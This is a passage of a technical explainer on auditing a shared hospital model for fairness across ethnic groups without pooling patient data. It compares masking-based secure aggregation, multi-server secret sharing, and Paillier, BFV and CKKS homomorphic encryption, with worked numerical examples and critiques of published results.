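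The alternative to asking people is to estimate. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census tables on surnames and places. For surname $s$ and location $\ell$, it computes the probability that a person belongs to category $r$ as

$$\Pr(r\mid s,\ell)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\Pr(\ell\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\Pr(\ell\mid r')}$$

The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each category, which Osoba and colleagues concede is probably false. They count people fractionally, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group adds 0.7 to that group's total and, if the model flags them, 0.7 to its flagged total. Both totals are sums, so an audit that can only add can compute them.

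Uncertain estimates of group membership mix the groups together, which usually shrinks the measured gap. Suppose every patient in the example gets an 80% probability for their actual group and 20% for the other. The estimated rate for group 0 is then 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 32% = 44.8%, and for group 1 it is 35.2%. The gap falls from 16 points to 9.6, so a model that should fail a 10-point tolerance passes.

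BISG also needs suitable census tables and agreed categories. Osoba and colleagues doubt that it would transfer easily to the EU, where countries define ethnicity differently and collect different data about it. European hospitals will mostly have to ask patients for their ethnicity.

### Whether people would share the data

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to such a request when cryptography protects their answers. The researchers recruited 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 responses. The proposed audit concerned hiring software and used *multi-party computation*, in which several organisations compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A trusted third party and the hiring company would each hold one masked part of a person's answer, and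 neither part alone would reveal the answer.

Participants had to answer three comprehension questions correctly before starting. They then chose between two versions of the audit, or rejected both, in each of five rounds. The versions differed in seven features, such as payment, purpose and storage location. Participants also ranked the features directly and rated the individual options, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

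Participants ranked the privacy mechanism first among the features and payment last, but payment had the most influence when they chose between complete designs. It had 23.6% of the total weight, followed by storage (20.3%) and the fairness objective (19.2%). The privacy mechanism had 15.1%.

Participants gave anonymisation and encryption alone an average rating of 76, which rose to 86 when the data was also split between organisations. They preferred research centres (77) to commercial companies (57) as the third party, and regulators (74) to the software's developers (64) as the monitor. They rated a request for demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications at 75, compared with 67 for demographic data alone. He and colleagues suggest that people saw the larger contribution as more useful. Non-white participants rated anonymisation and encryption alone at 80, compared with 74 among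 white participants.

An average rating of 86 does not mean that 86% of patients would answer, because nobody in the study handed over data for a real audit and everyone had already agreed to take a paid survey. Participation can be low, as the response to LinkedIn's voluntary survey shows. The study still suggests that a university would be a better third party than a software vendor, and that the hospitals should explain what the audit is for as well as how it protects the data. They should be more careful about offering payment, which could skew the sample because men and younger people responded to it more strongly.

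### What LinkedIn and Meta measured

LinkedIn now measures racial fairness with encrypted data. One team holds the race probabilities, which combine BISG with the survey answers, and a product team holds the model's outputs. The teams match members through encrypted identifiers, and the first team computes weighted totals on the encrypted outputs. The three hospitals could skip the matching because each keeps a patient's ethnicity and prediction in the same record.

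For a system that ranks members, Osoba and colleagues compared neighbouring ranks to see whether people from historically marginalised groups were ranked lower than their later outcomes justified, and found no such pattern in the top six ranks. For a system that recommends items, they compared recommendation quality across six racial and ethnic categories, and the groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped. However, every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues attribute this mainly to excluding members outside the US and in states with restrictive privacy laws, which left an unrepresentative sample.

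LinkedIn's rule, which reports a disparity only when confidence intervals don't overlap, is also easier to pass with less data. With 100 patients per group, the rates of 48% and 32% in the hospital example would have 95% intervals of about 38–58% and 23–41%. These overlap, so the 16-point gap would not count as a significant disparity. A certification rule has to be harder to pass when the sample is small. LinkedIn's intervals also ignore errors in the race estimates. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust the company about the result.

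Meta's approach to self-reported data involves more organisations. *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes how Meta began that year to invite US Instagram users to state their race or ethnicity in a survey run by YouGov. YouGov stored each answer under a random number without knowing whose it was, while Meta knew who had which number but not the answers. YouGov split every answer into shares and distributed them among universities and other outside partners, which could together add up a model's encrypted outputs for one group. The partners added noise and returned only the encrypted sum, which Meta could decrypt. Meta planned to check whether content by people of some races reached disproportionately many users and whether its models worked equally well for all groups. Meta (2023), a progress report published that January, describes the survey's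 launch but reports no measured gap between groups.

Meta has also used estimated race to measure the delivery of housing advertisements, under a settlement with the US government. Its system compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people eligible to see an advertisement with those of the people who see it, and adjusts delivery when the two audiences differ too much. This is close to demographic parity, because if both audiences have the same racial mix, each racial group is equally likely to be shown the advertisement.

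An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, examined how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race and computed the results, and the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) questions the accuracy of the race estimates. Meta assigns a person to a racial category once the probability for that category passes 50%. The paper also links difficulties in auditing the system to the noise Meta adds to protect these estimates, although anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate with the public method.

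The Boston Women's Workforce Council is a closer parallel to a federation. He et al. cite its use of multi-party computation to measure wage gaps by gender and race without requiring any participant to reveal private information.

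## Adding the counts with masks

Once the hospitals have run the model on the audit sample, each holds eight counts, and the auditor needs only the totals. For example, the model flags 120 group 1 patients at Hospital 1, 160 at Hospital 2 and 200 at Hospital 3. The aggregator should obtain the total, 480, without seeing any of the three counts. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, used masks to solve this problem for mobile phones that train a shared model.

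### Masks that cancel

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number from 0 to 9,999, called a mask. Hospitals 1 and 2 share 3,141, Hospitals 1 and 3 share 2,718, and Hospitals 2 and 3 share 1,618. In each pair, the lower-numbered hospital adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. They reduce the results modulo 10,000, which means adding or subtracting 10,000 until the result lies between 0 and 9,999.

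| Hospital | Count with masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 + 3,141 + 2,718 | 5,979 |
| 2 | 160 − 3,141 + 1,618 = −1,363 | 8,637 |
| 3 | 200 − 2,718 − 1,618 = −4,136 | 5,864 |

The three messages add up to 20,480, which is 480 modulo 10,000. In general, if $x_k$ is the count at hospital $k$, $s_{jk}$ is the mask that hospitals $j$ and $k$ share, and $R$ is the modulus, hospital $k$ sends

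$$y_k = x_k+\sum_{j>k}s_{kj}-\sum_{j<k}s_{jk} \pmod R$$

Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum of the $y_k$ equals the sum of the $x_k$.

Modular arithmetic makes the hiding complete. If Hospital 1 added two masks to its count without the modulus, anyone who saw a message of 50 would know that the count was at most 50. With addition modulo 10,000, every message is equally likely whatever the count. Bonawitz and colleagues state as a lemma that the messages look uniformly random except for their sum. Counts of 0, 0 and 480, with masks of 3,141, 2,838 and 1,778, would have produced the same three messages as the real counts.

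The modulus must be larger than any possible total. A modulus of 10,000 is enough for 3,000 patients, but it would reduce a total of 10,480 to 480. Each of the eight counts also needs its own masks. If a hospital used the same masks for two counts, anyone who saw both messages could subtract one from the other and get the difference between the counts.

### Agreeing on the masks

The hospitals can agree on masks even if all their messages pass through the aggregator. They use Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which starts from a public prime $p$ and a public base $g$. Hospital 1 picks a secret $a$ and publishes $g^a$ modulo $p$, and Hospital 2 picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$ modulo $p$. Each then raises the other's number to the power of its own secret, and both get $g^{ab}$ modulo $p$. With $p=23$, $g=5$ and secrets 3 and 7, they publish 10 and 17 and both arrive at 14. An eavesdropper could find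 these secrets by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

Both hospitals use the shared number to compute a seed for a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that expands a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. So one agreement supplies all eight masks. In *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning*, Taiello, Cansiz and colleagues (2024) tested a variant that mixes in the round number, so that one agreement provides fresh masks for every later round. They built it into Fed-BioMed, an open-source framework for medical research. Masking whole models took less than 1% of the total time when the hospitals' computers trained on ordinary processors, so masking eight counts takes almost no time.

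At this stage, a malicious aggregator could give Hospital 1 two public numbers of its own in place of the other hospitals'. It would then know all of Hospital 1's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having parties sign their public numbers with keys registered in a public directory. Three hospitals could instead compare the numbers by telephone.

### When a hospital drops out

Suppose Hospital 3 agrees on masks and then loses its connection. The other two hospitals' messages add up to 4,616, which is their true total of 280 plus the two masks they share with Hospital 3. The aggregator cannot remove these masks by itself.

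To prepare for this, each hospital uses Shamir's secret sharing to split its Diffie-Hellman secret into shares, one for each of the other hospitals. It encrypts the shares so that the aggregator can forward them without reading them. With a threshold of two, the hospital draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and each share is a point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the line is $7+5x$, the shares are 12 at $x=1$ and 17 at $x=2$. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point (again in modular arithmetic) reveals nothing about it. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. When Hospital 3 drops out, the survivors send their shares of its secret to the aggregator, which reconstructs the secret, recomputes the masks 2,718 and 1,618, and subtracts them to get 280.

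This creates a new danger if Hospital 3 was only slow. When its message of 5,864 arrives, the aggregator already has both masks and can calculate 5,864 + 2,718 + 1,618 = 10,200, which reveals the count of 200. A malicious aggregator could get the same result by falsely reporting that Hospital 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each party add another mask, which it generates alone from a private seed that it also splits into shares. If Hospital 3's private mask is 4,000, its late message reveals only 4,200. The aggregator must request shares of a party's Diffie-Hellman secret if that party has dropped out, or of its private seed if it has not. Honest parties never release shares of both for the same party. In the version for malicious aggregators, the parties also sign the list of survivors so that the aggregator cannot give them different lists.

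The threshold depends on whom the parties distrust. If the aggregator is malicious but acts alone, the threshold must exceed half the number of parties, which means two of the three hospitals. If the aggregator may also collude with one hospital, the threshold rises to three, and no hospital can drop out.

Recovery is essential for phones, which often lose their connections, but it can be slow. In a test with 500 parties and 100,000 numbers each, the server needed 2 seconds when nobody dropped out and 62 seconds when 10% did. Newer protocols reduce the number of messages. *DisAgg* (2026) describes one in which each party sends a single message per round and a committee of helpers provides what the server needs to remove the masks.

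The hospitals would do better to wait for Hospital 3 and start again. Without Hospital 3's counts, the measured flag rates are 52% for group 0 and 28% for group 1, a gap of 24 points instead of the true 16. Hospital 1 could also subtract its own 120 from the total of 280 and learn Hospital 2's count. Waiting is realistic because organisations fail relatively rarely and usually stay online from round to round, according to the survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022).

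### What leaks by design

Masks protect the inputs but leave the sum exact, so the aggregator learns all eight totals. Some totals reveal individual counts. For example, if the total for a cell is zero, every hospital's count in that cell is zero.

The hospitals can disclose less by summing only their signed contributions to the gap, which are +0.24, −0.08 and 0. Ezzeldin and colleagues' method does this in every training round. Masks need whole numbers, so the hospitals would multiply their contributions by 10,000 to get 2,400, −800 and 0. Modulo 10,000, −800 becomes 9,200, so the sum is 11,600, which reduces to 1,600 and represents a gap of 0.16.

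If Hospitals 2 and 3 collude by pooling their counts, they can subtract 160 and 200 from 480 to learn that Hospital 1 has 120. No protocol that publishes an exact total can prevent this. At most, such a protocol can protect the two remaining parties when the aggregator colludes with all the others. With three hospitals, the protection holds if the aggregator colludes with one of them. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) achieves this level of protection by combining masks with homomorphic encryption.

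Two audits together can also reveal a hospital's count that neither would reveal alone. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a server that adds the inputs of parties 1, 2 and 3 in one round and of parties 1 and 2 in the next. During training, the difference between the two sums only approximates party 3's input, because models change between rounds. Audit counts on a fixed sample do not change, so subtracting the total for Hospitals 1 and 2 from the total for all three gives Hospital 3's exact count, 480 − 280 = 200. Individual counts can also be calculated if each pair of hospitals runs an audit. The totals are 280 for Hospitals 1 and 2, 320 for Hospitals 1 and 3, and 360 for Hospitals 2 and 3, so Hospital 1's count is (280 + 320 − 360)/2 = 120.

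So and colleagues prove that if the server picks participants at random and their inputs stay the same, it can very probably reconstruct every input after as many rounds as there are parties. They propose putting parties into fixed batches that always take part together, so that subtracting totals can reveal only a batch's sum, not a single party's input. Three hospitals are too few for two such batches, so the aggregator should unmask a total only when all three have contributed.

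Even that rule does not protect a patient whose record changes between audits. If one person withdraws and the hospitals repeat the audit, the count in one cell falls by one, and anyone who knows who withdrew learns that person's group, outcome and prediction. The hospitals can hide this change by adding random noise to the totals, but not by using masks.

### Splitting the counts among several servers

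*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single aggregator with two, three or four servers that must not all collude. In one of its three-server schemes, Hospital 1 could write its count of 120 as 3,000 + 4,500 + 2,620 modulo 10,000. It sends the first and second pieces to server A, the second and third to server B, and the third and first to server C. Each server lacks one piece, so no server can work out anything about the count alone, but any two can reconstruct it. The servers add the corresponding pieces from all hospitals, and the three sums add up to 480 modulo 10,000.

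With this arrangement, the hospitals don't have to agree on masks with one another, and a hospital that drops out leaves no masks behind. The servers can also multiply, divide and compare the hidden numbers, though this requires extra messages. They could therefore calculate the gap and publish only whether it is within the tolerance, whereas the basic masking protocol reveals all eight totals to the aggregator. Pentyala and colleagues have the servers add noise to the hidden counts before anyone sees a result. They criticise Ezzeldin and colleagues for protecting each party's input but not the aggregate.

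The three-server scheme requires trust in the servers, because any two that collude can read every hospital's counts, even if there are a hundred hospitals. With masks, a colluding group learns only the total of the others' counts. The difference disappears if the three hospitals run the three servers themselves and publish the totals, because any two could calculate the third's counts by subtraction anyway.

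Parties should count locally first because it greatly shortens the running time. Adding local counts and deriving training weights took 0.02 seconds with three honest-but-curious servers and about 3.5 seconds with two servers, one of which might be malicious. Pentyala and colleagues also tested a method that corrects a finished model by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. The servers received every person's group, outcome and score in hidden form and tried 1,001 thresholds. On one data set, this took 2.2 hours in the three-server setting and almost 14 days in the two-server setting.

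### SaFer-FL: protected counts for fairer training

SaFer-FL goes back to a single server. In *Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning*, El Bacha, Akram and colleagues (2026) object that PrivFairFL's multiple servers are costly to run and must not collude. They use secure aggregation for both the counts and the model updates. Their version, from *Learning from Failures* by Mansouri, Önen and Ben Jaballah, uses threshold encryption, with long-term secret keys that cancel out in place of the masks.

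Before training, each party sends six protected numbers. Four are counts of its training records, one for each combination of group (unprivileged $un$ or privileged $p$) and outcome (0 or 1). The other two are a 1 and a 0 that indicate which group the party itself belongs to. This makes sense for a phone with one owner but not for a hospital that treats both groups. The server obtains the totals $C(s,y)$ for group $s$ and outcome $y$, the group sizes $N_{un}$ and $N_p$, and the numbers of parties $C_{un}$ and $C_p$. It then sends every party four weights:

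$$W(s,y)=\frac{N'}{4\,C(s,y)},\qquad N'=\frac{C_p\,N_{un}+C_{un}\,N_p}{C_p+C_{un}}$$

During training, a party multiplies the error on each record by the record's weight, so a mistake in a small cell counts more. If the hospitals' training data had the same make-up as the audit sample, $N'$ would be 1,500. Returning patients would have a weight of 0.71 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 0, and patients in group 1 who did not return would have a weight of 0.38. Each of the four cells would then have the same total weight.

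El Bacha and colleagues present $N'$ as their improvement on PrivFairFL, which uses the total number of records instead, but any positive number would give the same model. In their algorithm, each party divides its weighted error by the sum of its weights, and $N'$ cancels because it is a factor in every weight. The hospitals could therefore leave out the two numbers about the party's own group.

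The experiments used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with sex as the protected attribute. El Bacha and colleagues divided the criminal defendants in COMPAS among 20 artificial parties, and the model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In MovieLens, each of 75 users is a party, and the model predicts whether a user rates a film above 3. A smaller ε means more noise in the model updates and stronger privacy.

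| Training method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS equalized odds gap | MovieLens accuracy | MovieLens equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 70.8% | 0.076 | 62.4% | 0.141 |
| PrivFairFL, reweighting | – | – | 58.5% | 0.051 |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 70.4% | 0.018 | 62.0% | 0.014 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 10 | 69.4% | 0.023 | 61.2% | 0.032 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 5 | 68.8% | 0.018 | 59.8% | 0.038 |
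| SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 68.0% | 0.043 | 58.8% | 0.042 |

On COMPAS without noise, reweighting removes about three quarters of the gap and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. This gap is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. The usual equalized odds gap, which is the larger of the two differences, falls from 0.121 to 0.025, so the improvement holds under both definitions. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

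The MovieLens comparison is harder to trust. The PrivFairFL figures match those Pentyala and colleagues published for ε = 1, so they should be compared with SaFer-FL at ε = 1, where the gaps are 0.042 and 0.051 and the accuracies are almost equal. The gap of 0.141 for ordinary federated learning matches the one Pentyala and colleagues report for a model trained on pooled data, while their federated model had a gap of 0.096.

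El Bacha and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server and parties that behave honestly throughout. They say that noise gives the entire pipeline a differential privacy guarantee, but their algorithm adds noise only to the model updates. The parties protect the six numbers but add no noise to them, so the server sees their exact totals.

SaFer-FL also does not measure the gap privately. The counts it protects describe the training data and contain no predictions, so nobody can calculate an equalized odds gap from them. For the results in the table, the server ran each model on the combined test records of all parties. Real hospitals could not hand over those records, but after training they could use the same secure aggregation to add their eight audit counts from new patients. The auditor would still have to assume that the hospitals report those counts honestly.

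## Adding the counts with homomorphic encryption

With masks, the aggregator can only add up all the hospitals' messages. Homomorphic encryption allows more operations. Each hospital encrypts its counts with a public key, and the aggregator computes on the encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts.

Ali and colleagues sort the schemes by what they can compute. Partially homomorphic schemes can either add or multiply. Levelled schemes can do both, up to a fixed number of multiplications in a row. Fully homomorphic schemes can compute anything, but need much more computation. An audit total needs only addition, so a partially homomorphic scheme that adds is enough.

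### Paillier encryption

The best-known scheme that only adds is Paillier. Its secret key comes from two large primes, $p$ and $q$, and its public key is their product $n$. To encrypt a count $m$, a hospital picks a random number $r$ that shares no factor with $n$ and computes

$$c=(1+n)^m\cdot r^n \bmod n^2$$

The random number makes two encryptions of the same count look different. Without it, anyone who suspected that a count was 120 could encrypt 120 and compare.

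The count sits in an exponent, so multiplying ciphertexts adds counts. For the 120, 160 and 200 flagged patients in group 1,

$$(1+n)^{120}r_1^n\cdot(1+n)^{160}r_2^n\cdot(1+n)^{200}r_3^n=(1+n)^{480}(r_1r_2r_3)^n \pmod{n^2}$$

The right-hand side is an encryption of 480 with the random number $r_1r_2r_3$. The aggregator can also multiply a hidden count by a number it knows. For example, raising a ciphertext to the power 3 triples the count inside.

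Decryption uses a secret exponent $d$, which is a multiple of both $p-1$ and $q-1$ and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Raising a ciphertext to the power $d$ turns $r^n$ into 1 and leaves $(1+n)^m$ as it was. When $(1+n)^m$ is multiplied out, every term after the second contains $n^2$ and vanishes, so

$$c^d=(1+n)^m=1+mn \pmod{n^2}$$

The key holder subtracts 1 and divides by $n$. With $p=3$ and $q=5$, for example, $n$ is 15, $n^2$ is 225 and $d$ can be 16. Encrypting 2 with $r=2$ gives 158, and encrypting 3 with $r=7$ gives 28. Modulo 225, the product of these ciphertexts is 149 and $149^{16}$ is 76, or $1+5\cdot15$, so the sum is 5.

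In practice, $n$ has more than 600 digits, so all eight audit counts fit into one plaintext if each gets its own block of six digits. The blocks add up separately as long as no total exceeds 999,999.

### Splitting the key

If the aggregator held $d$, it could decrypt each hospital's ciphertext before adding anything. Giving the same key to every hospital but not to the aggregator keeps each hospital's data private only if no key holder colludes with the aggregator, as Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026) point out in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier Paillier design for this weakness in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*.

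Threshold decryption divides the key so that nobody holds all of it. In the small example, the three hospitals could hold shares of 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16. Each hospital raises 149 to the power of its share, modulo 225, and the results are 151, 74 and 224. Multiplying these partial decryptions modulo 225 gives 76, the same result as before. Real shares are enormous random numbers.

The hospitals can send their partial decryptions directly to the auditor, so that only the auditor learns the totals. Before decrypting, they should check that the ciphertext encrypts the total, because a malicious aggregator could send them Hospital 1's ciphertext instead. If the aggregator publishes all three ciphertexts, each hospital can check this by multiplying them itself.

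If decryption requires every hospital's key share, one hospital going offline blocks the result. Shamir's secret sharing, which the masking protocol uses to recover from dropouts, lets any $t$ parties decrypt. But $t$ colluding parties can then read everyone's individual counts if they obtain the ciphertexts. For three hospitals that all see the totals, a threshold of two reveals nothing extra, because two colluding hospitals could already find the third's counts by subtracting their own from the totals.

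Threshold keys are awkward to set up with Paillier. Either a trusted dealer picks $p$ and $q$ and deletes them afterwards, or the hospitals run a slow joint protocol to generate $n$.

### BFV and CKKS

BFV and CKKS, two newer schemes, make this step easier and can also multiply. In simplified form, their ciphertext is a pair of numbers $(c_0,c_1)$ with

$$c_0=-c_1s+\Delta m+e \pmod q$$

Here $s$ is the secret key, $c_1$ is random, $\Delta$ is a large scaling factor and $e$ is a small random error. Anyone who knows $s$ can compute $c_0+c_1s=\Delta m+e$. A hospital can encrypt its count without knowing $s$ by randomizing a published encryption of zero, then adding its scaled count and fresh errors. The aggregator adds two ciphertexts by adding their first parts and, separately, their second parts.

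BFV and CKKS handle the error differently. Suppose $\Delta$ is 1,000 and the three hospitals' scaled counts, with errors, are 120,007, 159,996 and 200,009, which add up to 480,012. BFV rounds this sum to the nearest multiple of 1,000 and returns 480, while CKKS leaves the error in and returns 480.012. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, explain that CKKS is appealing because real-world data contain measurement errors anyway, and tolerating a little more inaccuracy makes long computations much more efficient.

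An audit gains little from this, because adding a few ciphertexts barely increases the error and patient counts are whole numbers on which every auditor should agree. BFV therefore suits counts better. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that the two schemes perform comparably for averaging model parameters, which are fractions.

In the real schemes, $s$, $m$ and both parts of the ciphertext are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and each coefficient of $m$ can carry a separate count. If $m$ has 8,192 coefficients, the eight audit counts use eight of them. A larger audit could use all 8,192 to hold a four-count table for each of the 2,048 groups that eleven yes-or-no attributes define. In both cases the ciphertext takes up about 123 kilobytes with 60 bits per coefficient, compared with 768 bytes for a Paillier ciphertext with a 3,072-bit $n$.

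Splitting the key is simple because the secret is a sum, $s=s_1+s_2+s_3$. Each hospital picks its own share and publishes a value computed from it, and these values add up to the public key. To decrypt, each hospital computes $c_1$ times its share. *PANTHERIA* (Alexandru, Al Badawi et al., 2026) reports that two open-source libraries, OpenFHE and Lattigo, offer threshold versions of BFV and CKKS, in which decryption requires either all parties or any $t$ of them. The current versions protect only against honest-but-curious participants. The team plans to submit versions that protect against malicious participants, with up to 64 parties, to the US standards institute NIST.

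### How a shared CKKS result can reveal the key

A decrypted CKKS result contains the encryption error $e$, so sharing it can expose the secret key $s$. Someone who has the total's ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$ and the unrounded result $\Delta m+e$ can subtract $c_0$ to get $c_1s$, then divide by $c_1$ to recover $s$. BFV decryption removes $e$, so the same subtraction doesn't give $c_1s$.

Li and Micciancio carried out such attacks against all the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS. The attacks were passive and recovered keys within seconds from computations as simple as a mean. In one of their scenarios, hospitals upload encrypted patient records to a cloud service. An investigator at one hospital who receives the answer to a legitimate query may be able to use it to recover the key and read every hospital's records. In the audit, the key would decrypt the individual counts sent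 to the aggregator.

Making new keys for every audit does not solve the problem, because one unrounded result can be enough. There are two main remedies:

- *Noise flooding* means adding much larger random noise to a result before sharing it, to drown out the encryption error. According to Bossuat, Costache and colleagues, in *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, the noise needed for a security proof grows exponentially with the security level, which makes the scheme substantially less efficient.
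- *Rounding* means cutting off all the digits that the error could have affected. Bossuat and colleagues develop this method and report that it costs only a few bits of precision.

In *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, Ogilvie (2025) works on reducing the noise that must be added.

Even with BFV, threshold decryption requires each hospital to add noise to its partial decryption. If Hospital 1 sent exactly $c_1s_1$, anyone could divide by $c_1$ and obtain its key share. *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* (Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues, 2025) objects that adding this noise requires large parameters and is too slow for many applications. *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) proposes hiding the partial decryptions with pseudorandom masks.

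BFV also depends on its rounding always being correct. If errors build up beyond half of $\Delta$, the result is wrong, and an attacker who sees which results are wrong can learn about the key. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues used this to build a key-recovery attack on the basic forms of BFV and similar schemes in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*. Their attack can take up to about a million computations and decryptions, whereas the hospitals decrypt one sum of three ciphertexts. The hospitals can choose $\Delta$ large enough to make a rounding error practically impossible, and the extra noise adds very little overhead for a single ciphertext.

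### Revealing only pass or fail

Adding and multiplying do not include dividing, so the simplest audit decrypts the totals and then divides 720 and 480 by 1,500. But the hospitals may want to hide the totals and reveal only whether the gap is below 5 points. Let $F_g$ be the number of flagged patients in group $g$ and $N_g$ the size of the group. Multiplying out the fractions turns the question into

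$$20\,|F_0N_1-F_1N_0|<N_0N_1$$

The calculation simplifies further if the hospitals publish the group sizes. With 1,500 people per group, the model passes if $|F_0-F_1|$ is less than 75. The aggregator can compute an encryption of $720-480=240$ by subtraction alone, which leaves only the comparison to do.

The comparison takes the most computation. CKKS can evaluate only polynomials, which are smooth, while the answer to a comparison jumps from no to yes. A polynomial that separates a gap of 4.9 points from one of 5.1, when the gap could be anything up to 100, needs a degree on the order of a thousand. Computing it takes about ten multiplications in a row, whereas adding the counts takes none, and each multiplication requires larger ciphertexts and more processing.

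TFHE, a scheme that encrypts individual bits and computes with logic gates, can compare the counts exactly. Adding and comparing them would take a few hundred gates. Alexandru and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which the slow step of each gate already took less than 0.1 seconds, so the comparison would take tens of seconds at most. The hospitals could also leave the comparison to several servers that hold pieces of the counts, as in the scheme by Pentyala and colleagues.

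The auditor also can't calculate a confidence interval from a yes-or-no answer. The hospitals therefore have to set the limit low enough beforehand to allow for sampling error, as in the earlier calculation, where the measured gap had to be below 3.7 points to certify a true gap below 5.

### Encrypted fairness scores that weight a model

*Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag et al., 2025) uses encryption for a task that plain masks cannot do. It adapts FairFed, a training method that gives more weight in the average to parties whose local fairness scores are close to the global one. The server sees the local scores in ordinary FairFed. The adapted version encrypts them, partly because the paper's experiments suggest that a fairness score helps an attacker work out whose records were in the training data.

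Each round has four steps, after the parties have jointly created a threshold CKKS key:

1. Each party encrypts its model update and its local fairness score.
2. The server computes an encrypted weight for each party from its encrypted score, and multiplies the party's update by it.
3. The server adds up the weighted updates and, separately, the weights.
4. At least $t$ parties decrypt the two sums together, and the parties divide one by the other.

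FairFed multiplies a party's usual weight by $e^{-\beta|F_i-F|}$, where $F_i$ is the local score, $F$ is the global score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential and the absolute value are both hard to compute under encryption. Bendoukha and colleagues replace the whole expression with

$$1-\beta(F_i-F)^2$$

This has degree 2, and squaring makes the absolute value unnecessary, but the penalties differ from FairFed's. With $\beta=1$, a party whose score is 10 points from the global one loses 1% of its weight, compared with about 10% in FairFed. For the small differences common in practice, the result is therefore close to an ordinary average. At 90 points the new penalty is harsher, 81% instead of 59%. In the three-hospital example neither version would change the result, because all three local gaps are zero and every hospital gets the same factor.

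In unencrypted tests on census data, the degree-2 formula left an equal opportunity gap of 0.010. Approximating the absolute value with polynomials of degree up to 9, and the exponential with another polynomial, left gaps of 0.15 to 0.17. The precision and recall values printed beside the 0.010 figure are identical to those for a different experiment in the same paper, so at least one of the two tables contains a copying error, and the 0.010 figure may be unreliable.

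The encrypted version trained models for ten parties over 300 rounds. On the COMPAS data, the demographic parity gap was still between 11 and 17 points. The parties also corrected their own data during training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the encrypted weights.

Bendoukha and colleagues list no step for computing the global score, and their error analysis assumes that the server already knows it. The hospitals' private audit could supply it. The paper's security analysis also does not discuss the attack by Li and Micciancio, although the parties see decrypted CKKS results in every round. The paper presents the error in these results as a benefit for privacy.

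### What the encryption costs

Using polynomials with 8,192 ($2^{13}$) coefficients, the server took about 10 seconds on a laptop processor to combine the encrypted updates of 100 parties, and 47 seconds for 500 parties. Creating the threshold key for 100 parties took 9 seconds when any 5 could decrypt, and 146 seconds when decryption needed 80.

Bendoukha and colleagues put the overhead of encryption at 5% of the total running time for two small models, and at 2% for an image model that takes longer to train. Their breakdown for 100 parties, with 4,096 coefficients and a threshold of 25, shows where the time goes:

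| Step | Seconds per round |
|---|---|
| Local training | 53 |
| Encryption | 0.003 |
| Computing the weights | 1.2 |
| Combining the updates | 1.8 |
| Joint decryption | 1.7 |

Their total of 16,800 seconds for 300 rounds matches these figures only if the joint decryption is left out. Including it raises the overhead to about 9% of the training time, which is still modest.

An audit needs much less computation and communication because it happens once, involves no weights and uses only a few places in one ciphertext per hospital. The server's time grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the server would need less than a second for three hospitals. The hospitals would exchange about 0.37 megabytes to decrypt one ciphertext of 8,192 coefficients. Bendoukha and colleagues report this figure in gigabytes, but their formula gives megabytes.

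### Masks or encryption

Bendoukha and colleagues give three reasons for preferring encryption to masks. First, masks cancel only in a plain sum. In the earlier example, the hospitals sent 5,979, 8,637 and 5,864. If the aggregator doubled Hospital 1's message to give it more weight, it would get 6,459 modulo 10,000 instead of the correct 600. Second, masks need a new setup whenever the group of parties changes. Third, masks reveal the combined model to the server after every round, whereas threshold encryption reveals it only to the parties.

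These are good reasons for weighted training, but they matter little in an audit, where the hospitals need a plain sum and the same three hospitals run the audit once. If the aggregator must not see the total, Hospital 1 can add one more random number to its count and tell only the auditor what it was. Masks are also simpler, because there are no errors to control and no decryption key to protect. Eight masked counts modulo 10,000 fit into 16 bytes, while a BFV ciphertext takes 123 kilobytes.

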